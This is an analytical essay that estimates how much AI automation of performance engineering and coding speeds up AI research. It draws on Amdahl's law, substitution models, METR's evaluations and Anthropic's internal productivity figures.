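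An evolutionary search, in which a model learned from earlier results in its prompt, worked well at first. Within ten rounds it found a training recipe that took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. On the other problem it scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, the update rule that many of the kernel-training groups use. The 1.8x training speedup is largely due to a slow baseline, since speedrun contestants can now do a similar training job in under 80 seconds. The models often had meaningful ideas, but the ideas tended to stop improving early in the search.

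Reinforcement learning did less well. Training the model on the results of its ideas raised their average quality but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably worked. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on kernels, with many small speedups and few large ones. This pattern does more harm in research than in kernel work, because a company can use many small speedups, while research often depends on the few ideas that turn out to matter, and a model that avoids risky ideas is unlikely to find them.

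### Work that experts have to grade

METR has recently tried to test some of the judgment that automatic scores don't measure. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. On METR's original tasks, mostly in software, this length had been doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

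In one of the new tasks, models design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. A model writing a kernel is given a way to check its work, but here it has to invent the check and decide what is worth checking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

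The same update found clear progress. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model may be rated above the bar without producing anything useful because METR's bar is lower than what its own staff would want to use, or because most of the rejected designs came from weaker models. The rating also rests on expert opinion, which Si and colleagues found to be unreliable before anyone has tried the idea.

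Models fall short in a similar way on ordinary work at research organizations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of overall capability.

### A lasting gap or a delay?

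AI generally does worse as the work gets harder to check. It sets records on kernels and speedruns, solves a research problem once people have defined a score for it, and struggles to design an evaluation that experts would use. One interpretation is that this pattern will last because reinforcement learning improves whatever developers can score. Models would then continue to improve quickly on checkable work and only slowly elsewhere, and high kernel scores would be very weak evidence of how well they do the rest of research.

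Alternatively, AI may be acquiring judgment later than engineering skill. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did the ability to explain jokes. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a model without much taste could still do most of the work. If the delay were steady, kernel scores would give useful early warning of when similar progress would follow in the rest of research.

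Whether the gap is widening would distinguish the two. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply for OpenAI's and Google's models with the horizons the companies measured on their own work, both at 80% reliability. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so performance on real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks.

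That calculation works only if both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam argues that they don't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, and a kernel score would become less useful each year for forecasting when the rest of AI research would follow.

But four months is a short period, and the benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolations from an index of general capability. Some tasks that employees give a model may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon would be very short however capable it was. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap in OpenAI's data means.

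It is also uncertain whether checkability explains the pattern, because open-ended tasks tend to be longer, depend on more background knowledge and resemble the training data less. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to limitations of the data and method, but also came to doubt that any simple, measurable property of a task explains the difference.

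The evidence that the gap is closing is strongest for work that is easiest to score. Reproducing papers and beating speedrun records went from very hard to routine, or nearly so, in one or two years. For judgment, the evidence is a change in METR's rating of evaluation designs and a rise from 51% to 64% on moments chosen because a person had gone wrong. Both suggest improvement, but neither is good enough for estimating a rate. Some catching up is clearly happening, but there is much less evidence that the rest of research will follow kernels after a fixed delay.

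This lack of evidence partly reflects the shortage of hard-to-verify benchmarks that Wei pointed out. Even METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which measured how much AI helps researchers, used the easily scored task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Observing real research inside a company avoids relying on such tasks but brings other problems. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

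Naam calls the preference for checkable tasks a selection bias. It makes AI look better at research than it is, but it also hides any progress on tasks that are harder to check. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Repeating Si's experiment every year with the latest models would be one way to establish them, since it measures how ideas turn out instead of how they sound. Each repeat would take thousands of hours of expert work, and the models that wrote the ideas would probably be out of date by the time the reviews came in.

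## Models of how far one automated part can speed the whole

Simple models put limits on how much faster AI research would go if AI took over performance engineering completely and nothing else changed. Most of these limits depend on performance engineering's original share of the research work.

### Amdahl's law and staff time

The simplest limit is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and speed up a share p of it by a factor s. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p ÷ s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole job:

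S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The untouched part remains however large s becomes, so S can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose performance engineering takes 10% of the staff time in a research project. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the project needs 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the original staff time, a speedup of 1.10. If AI does all the performance engineering, the project needs 0.90 of the original staff time, a speedup of 1.11.

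| Share of staff time | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Most of the benefit comes early. At a 10% share, going from a tenfold speedup to full automation adds about one percentage point.

AI companies don't seem to have published the real share. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the data they would most like companies to release, including even a simple split of staff into researchers and engineers. METR estimates that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model design. At a company with 500 technical staff and one new design a year, that would be 1% of staff time. This leaves out work on training code and the hours that ordinary researchers spend getting their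 own experiments to run at a tolerable speed. With those included, 5% or 10% seems possible, and 30% seems high.

### The share of running time

Amdahl's law applies to machine time too, and here there is a real figure to work from. Google's AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel took a share p of the training time, running it 1.23 times as fast saved

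p × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) = 0.187 × p

Setting this equal to 1% gives p = 5.3%. The 23% may instead be a cut in running time, since VentureBeat quotes one of the developers as saying that the team improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%. In that case, the share was 4.3%. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, which would put the share anywhere between 2.7% and 8%.

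Under the central estimate, the improved kernel takes up 4.4% of the new, slightly shorter training time. Further work on it can only save less than that, because the multiplication can't be instantaneous. If the kernel now runs at half the speed the hardware allows, a perfect version would save 2.2%.

Performance engineers work on many kernels, and nearly all of a training run consists of kernels and the communication between chips. For their work as a whole, p is therefore close to 1, and the hardware limits the speedup more than Amdahl's law does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Other algorithmic progress has had far more room. By their figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

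### More experiments from the same chips

The calculation for staff time omits the benefit of faster code to everyone else. If experiments run 1.3 times as fast, researchers can run 1.3 times as many on the same chips, regardless of who wrote the kernels.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research has a rough model that includes both effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives it as

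pace of AI R&D ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

AI R&D here means improving algorithms, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labor and compute doubles the pace, while doubling labor alone raises it by 46%.

Suppose full automation of performance engineering multiplies labor by 1.11 and faster kernels multiply effective compute by 1.3. Labor then contributes 1.11^0.55 = 1.06 and compute contributes 1.3^0.45 = 1.13, so the pace of research rises by a factor of 1.19. The faster kernels contribute about twice as much to this speedup as the saved staff time. In this model, they contribute more than the saved time whenever they raise effective compute by over 14%.

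The next table gives the pace for other combinations, with performance engineering fully automated in each.

| Share of staff time | Compute unchanged | Compute × 1.3 | Compute × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.66 |

Which column applies to a company depends on how inefficient its research code is today. Google's 1% saving on Gemini would make almost no difference, whereas Meta reported throughput gains of 25% and 60% for two ads models. Experimental code probably has more room for speedup than production code, since few people bother to tune a program that will run for a week. Still, at a 10% staff share, the average experiment would have to run 4.1 times as fast to double the pace of R&D.

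Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. Over that range, the example's figure of 1.19 would vary from 1.24 to 1.16.

The 1.11 figure is generous unless the gain comes from researchers who each spend less time on optimization. The model's labor term represents everyone working faster. Moving performance engineers to other work instead adds people to that work, and Redwood Research considers extra people much less useful than faster ones.

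Greenblatt also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to ever larger training runs, so a speedup of 1.19 in R&D becomes 2/3 × 1.19 + 1/3 = 1.13 for AI progress as a whole. Faster kernels would also let those training runs do more with the same hardware, but this gain would come only once. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so an extra 30% equals about two months of growth.

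### From strict bottlenecks to easy replacement

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of performance engineering, however cheap it gets. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use σ% more of it relative to the other.

At σ = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so the scarcer one alone limits output. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. Greenblatt's formula has σ = 1 between labor and compute, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

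If people shift their time to wherever it does most good, speeding up a share p of the work by a factor s gives

S = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Putting σ = 0 into this formula gives back Amdahl's law, which is therefore the most pessimistic member of a family. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes S = s^p. For work that takes 10% of staff time, the family looks like this:

| σ | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Fully automated |
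|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.58 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.90 | 10.9 | no limit |

The bottom row can't be right for performance engineering, because it implies that a company could make research almost eleven times as productive just by optimizing code 100 times as fast. Experiments that take less compute can replace some judgment, since a researcher who can test ten ideas doesn't have to guess which is best. But this substitution stops once the code reaches the roofline, the fastest speed the hardware allows. σ is probably fairly high while research code is still slow and falls towards zero as the code approaches that limit.

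At σ = 0.25, the gain of 1.15 from full automation is the product of 1.11 from moving performance engineers to other work and 1.04 from unlimited optimization. At σ = 0, the gain is 1.11 and comes entirely from moving the engineers. If the company dismissed them instead, it would save their salaries but research would not go any faster. If they moved but were only half as good at their new work, the gain would be 1.06.

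None of these formulas accounts for changes in which experiments people run. Researchers presumably drop some new designs because a fair test would first require weeks of kernel writing, and an agent that writes the kernel overnight would let them test some of those designs. The value of these extra experiments doesn't appear as time saved, because nobody would have spent the time without the agent. It could exceed the value of all the time saved if one of the designs turned out to be important, or be close to zero if researchers were already dropping the right ones.

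### Weak links in ordinary software

Economists call the slow steps in a production process weak links. Michael Kremer described the idea in 1993, and Charles Jones and others have since applied it to growth and to AI. If the steps complement one another, even unlimited output from one of them raises total output by only a limited amount.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this on more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared developers who had adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and followed them for 30 weeks. The effects below are for developers who use all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

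| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, which is close to a strict bottleneck. The extra releases may not have reached many people. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

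Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people often start using a tool just before a busy period. To see how much of the increase in coding this could explain, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI. These developers' commits settled about 23% higher, far below the effect of the AI agents, so timing probably explains only a small part of the increase.

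Release counts are harder to interpret. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one, and the effect was still growing months after adoption. The count also leaves out any contribution from unattended agents, which can't publish a release themselves. The true gain in useful software could therefore be well above 30%, though the count would have to miss a lot of value for the gain to be near 17-fold.

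Before a faster kernel speeds up research, someone has to trust it, merge it and run a worthwhile experiment. Code in a GitHub project also has to pass through later stages before release, though AI companies differ from the average GitHub project and a research result isn't a software release.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, drew a much more dramatic conclusion about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what one researcher gets done. He based it on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

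The simplest version of the argument has three assumptions. Researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI doesn't help with the other half, and σ between the two is 1. Then

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's more surprising finding is that the choice of σ hardly matters:

| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
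| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are hard to substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in total output then requires coding to be more than 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same output. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel best when output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold.

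An eightfold rise also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and coding took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would do twice as much research and need only twice as much code. By the same reasoning, Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, since they would require even more extreme speedups.

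With Greenblatt's exponent, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes AI R&D 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Kwa treats this as the research acceleration. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast.

The same difference affects estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace. Kwa estimates about 3.5x and Greenblatt 5.3x, while Greenblatt puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8x. Anthropic has said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be 40x if its staff's estimate of 4x is right. Redwood Research finds 40x very hard to believe.

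The main objection to Kwa's argument is that a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a line of human code. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. If half of that code is of almost no use, 2.2 times as much remains, and the uplift is 1.5. R&D would then be about 1.24 times as fast, instead of 1.77.

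Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level within two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025. This is a good answer on verbosity, but it doesn't address low-value code, which would also increase as models got better at producing it.

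Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a web page showing the dependencies between one project's tasks. People build these things because AI has made them quick to build. If an engineer would once have refused to spend a day on a task, the task is worth less than a day's work, even if AI now does it in minutes. The uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7 in a version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes AI speeds up high-stakes code less. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

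The GitHub data offer a rough outside test of the square-root rule. With 17.3 times as many lines, the rule predicts 4.2 times as much final output, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. The rule would hold there only if releases understated useful output by a factor of three. AI researchers may well choose what to code more carefully than hobbyists do, and they don't have to find users. Still, the comparison suggests that the assumption about the value of the extra code matters far more than the choice of σ.

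The argument also assumes that researchers spent half their working time on coding, which is roughly the median answer Kwa got by asking people. With a share of 30%, the uplift would be 1.9. The argument also covers all kinds of coding, of which performance engineering is one part, so an uplift of 2.8, if real, would be little evidence of what faster kernels contributed.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

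Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labor and compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose during those years and compute became much cheaper, so companies that could easily substitute compute for labor should have shifted strongly towards compute.

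On the simplest reading, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, so σ = 2.58. But researchers may learn little from experiments much smaller than the largest current models, and those models kept growing. The relevant input would then be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and their price rose faster than wages. With that change, the same data give σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments a strict bottleneck.

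The two readings give different results for the earlier example, in which labor rises by a factor of 1.11 and effective compute by 1.3. If σ is 2.58, the pace of R&D rises by a factor of 1.19, the same as in Greenblatt's model, because σ makes little difference to changes this small. If research needs labor and frontier experiments in fixed proportions, the pace rises by a factor of only 1.11, because labor grows less than compute and so limits it.

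It could also not rise at all. Faster kernels make the company's flagship training run cheaper too, and the company may spend the saving on a larger flagship model. Near-frontier experiments then have to grow as well, so the company can afford no more of them than before, and extra staff can't help without more experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 company-years of data, with headcounts that mix researchers and other employees. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant. They warn that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong.

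The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of nearly 0.7, when the data are restricted to 2020 and later, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but they fall on opposite sides of 1. Above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers could in principle keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, while below 1 the shortage of chips would eventually stop them from doing so, unless new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved.

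### Conclusions that survive different assumptions

The estimated gain from automating performance engineering depends on the model. With a 10% staff share and 30% more effective compute, it ranges from zero to about 24%. Without better data on how companies divide their staff and chips, there is little reason to trust any single figure in that range.

The speedup still has an upper limit. In the most favorable case in the earlier table, performance engineering used to take 30% of staff time and faster code doubles effective compute. Even with the exponents in Greenblatt's range that give the largest speedup, the pace of R&D rises by a factor of 1.8. Doubling the pace would require either that research code today runs at well under half its possible speed or that optimization could easily replace other research work. The first is quite likely for particular prototypes but seems doubtful as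 an average over everything a large AI company runs.

The benefit is also a one-off. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one component quickly and progress then slows because the other components limit further gains. Suppose two processes each account for half of a cost. Making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.82 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement to the same process raises overall efficiency by only 9%.

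They also estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Each additional point on Epoch AI's index of overall capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so one-point gains are frequent. In the 1.19 example, fully automating performance engineering would raise productivity enough for one point and part of a second. For AI as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues put the recent productivity gain at no more than about 9% per point, using a staff estimate that they consider too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise.

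As long as σ is below 1, widening the share of work that AI can do matters more in the long run than making AI faster at work it already does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this distinction, in which better technology both yields more AI research labor from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of work that only people can do. If that share is 90%, the limit is 1.11 times. Halving the share to 45% raises the limit to 2.22 times, and halving it again to 22.5% raises it to 4.44 times. Faster kernels let a company run more AI workers on the same chips, but they don't let those workers do any new tasks. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it can't be used to estimate how much experiments would gain from faster kernels.

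A kernel score that keeps rising after AI has replaced the engineers is therefore weak evidence of faster research. The human-only share would be a better indicator, and companies could estimate it from records of how staff spend their time. To find out how far labor and compute can replace each other, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey of research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

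## Evidence from inside AI companies

The models of research speedup depend on figures that only AI companies have, such as how staff spend their time and how many experiments they run. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of these figures, and METR spent eleven weeks inspecting Anthropic. Nearly all the figures describe AI research as a whole, so they are better evidence of whether it has sped up than of what faster kernels contributed.

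### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models became able to work alone for longer.

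Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The 80% share is even less informative about speed. If an engineer used to write a program in an hour, and now spends an hour instructing Claude and checking the result, Claude's share goes from zero to 100% but the engineer saves no time.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its staff, and the median respondent estimated that they got about four times as much done with AI. But as with the extra code, some of the extra work may be worth little. Suppose a researcher used to finish 10 tasks a month and now finishes 40. If 25 of the 30 extra tasks are each worth a fifth of an ordinary task, the researcher's output is worth only twice as much as before.

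In a smaller survey about Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. With so few respondents, the share of similar staff who hold that view could be anywhere from almost none to about 27%. Who answers also matters, since a manager and an engineer may picture the entry-level job differently.

METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of this kind in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options. The survey of 130 people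 was larger, but it still relied on people's estimates of their own productivity, which METR had previously found unreliable.

### Why Anthropic's April estimate was below two

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by well under a factor of two. The gains for individual researchers could still be much larger, because experiments also need compute. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, which combines labor and compute, a fourfold increase in labor speeds up AI progress by a factor of about 1.75.

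Early in Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview, some staff credited the model with major research contributions. The company looked into these claims and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed, which gave it another reason for caution. Such claims are hard to judge because a person may have supplied the idea that made the model's work valuable, and that is easy to overlook when the model wrote all the code.

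Greenblatt also doubted the fourfold figure. In the post from Redwood Research, he guessed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55 overall and about 1.75 in research engineering. With the overall figure as input, his model gives a speedup of about 1.18 for AI progress. He stressed that these were low-confidence guesses. Still, the higher figure for engineering fits the expectation that AI will help most with work that is easy to check, though research engineering covers far more than performance work.

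By August, Anthropic's position had shifted slightly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its new risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

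METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise as models improve. The index uses the values that best fit all the known scores, given that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

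Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. This method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The estimate depends on which models go into the index and where the analyst looks for a change in the trend. In Anthropic's own April figures, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 (1.86 times as fast) with the change placed at Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times as fast) with the change placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second increase was larger because very few models came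 after that point and one of them was the unusually strong Mythos Preview.

By the autumn METR had more models to work with, including some that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the additional models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The forum user dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), instead fitted the same data with a sudden jump at Mythos Preview and somewhat faster growth afterwards.

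| Analysis | New growth rate ÷ old growth rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay | 1.63, plus a one-off jump |

All of these figures are above 1, so Anthropic's scores probably started to rise faster, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers' models. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

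METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the benchmarks in the index mostly have clear answers. Developers can train models on similar tasks with automatic rewards, so scores can rise quickly without work that has no clear answer improving as much. A doubling of the index's growth rate therefore doesn't mean that models' ability to choose experiments is improving twice as fast. Nor does it mean that Anthropic is doing twice as much research, because nobody knows how much research it takes to gain one point on the index.

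METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If growth rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised growth to 1.72 times the old rate. If the true figure is 1.4 rather than 1.9, AI alone would have raised growth to 1.32 times the old rate. METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

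Readers can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

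### Other explanations for faster growth

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the change in Anthropic's trend has little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's scores began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Few people credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic benefited from the same training method, but later.

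This explanation fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, and it could help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when the index includes other developers. It fits less well with METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence for that estimate. The two explanations make different predictions. After OpenAI's change in 2024, its scores grew at a roughly constant rate. If Anthropic's do the same, nostalgebraist's explanation will seem more likely. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, growth should keep getting faster unless something else holds it back.

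A one-off jump, as in dprkay's version, would also weaken the case for continuing acceleration. Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, and moving to a larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later research. But dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, and expects that using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic also sped up later work somewhat.

### How much of the acceleration came from compute

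METR was confident that faster growth in the compute used to train the final model didn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need compute for the experiments that find improvements, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR underestimated the contribution of this experimental compute.

Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's model, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If AI doubles what researchers get done, they have twice as many ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more useful and the company has a strong reason to buy more. If research compute also doubles, then

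pace = 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

More labor and more compute contribute to this doubling in a ratio of 55 to 45. Applying the ratio to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. METR attributed the remaining 20% to other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, adds that one Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

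The argument also reduces how much AI must be helping each researcher to explain the faster pace. If compute for experiments hadn't grown, doubling the pace would take the 3.5-fold researcher uplift that Kwa estimated. If compute grows at the same rate as labor, doubling labor is enough. METR's estimate of faster progress therefore supports the largest claims about researcher uplift less strongly than it first appears to.

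Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic can keep buying chips, or taking them from other uses, at the same cost per chip. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add fewer chips, and AI will deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to reach METR's 80%, the cost of the next chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled. The company might also have been slow to move chips into research, but AI's share would then reach 80% only if compute had grown by less than a third of the ideal amount, in logarithmic terms. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading AI company would be so slow.

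OpenAI's experience supports Tadepalli on this point. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the number of chips it allocated to experiments with that class of models fell by 59% within a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week. OpenAI can evidently move research compute quickly, at least between similar kinds of work.

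It is less clear that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, while progress was fairly steady, so research compute could explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster. Total spending can't show whether it did, because it includes the cost of serving customers.

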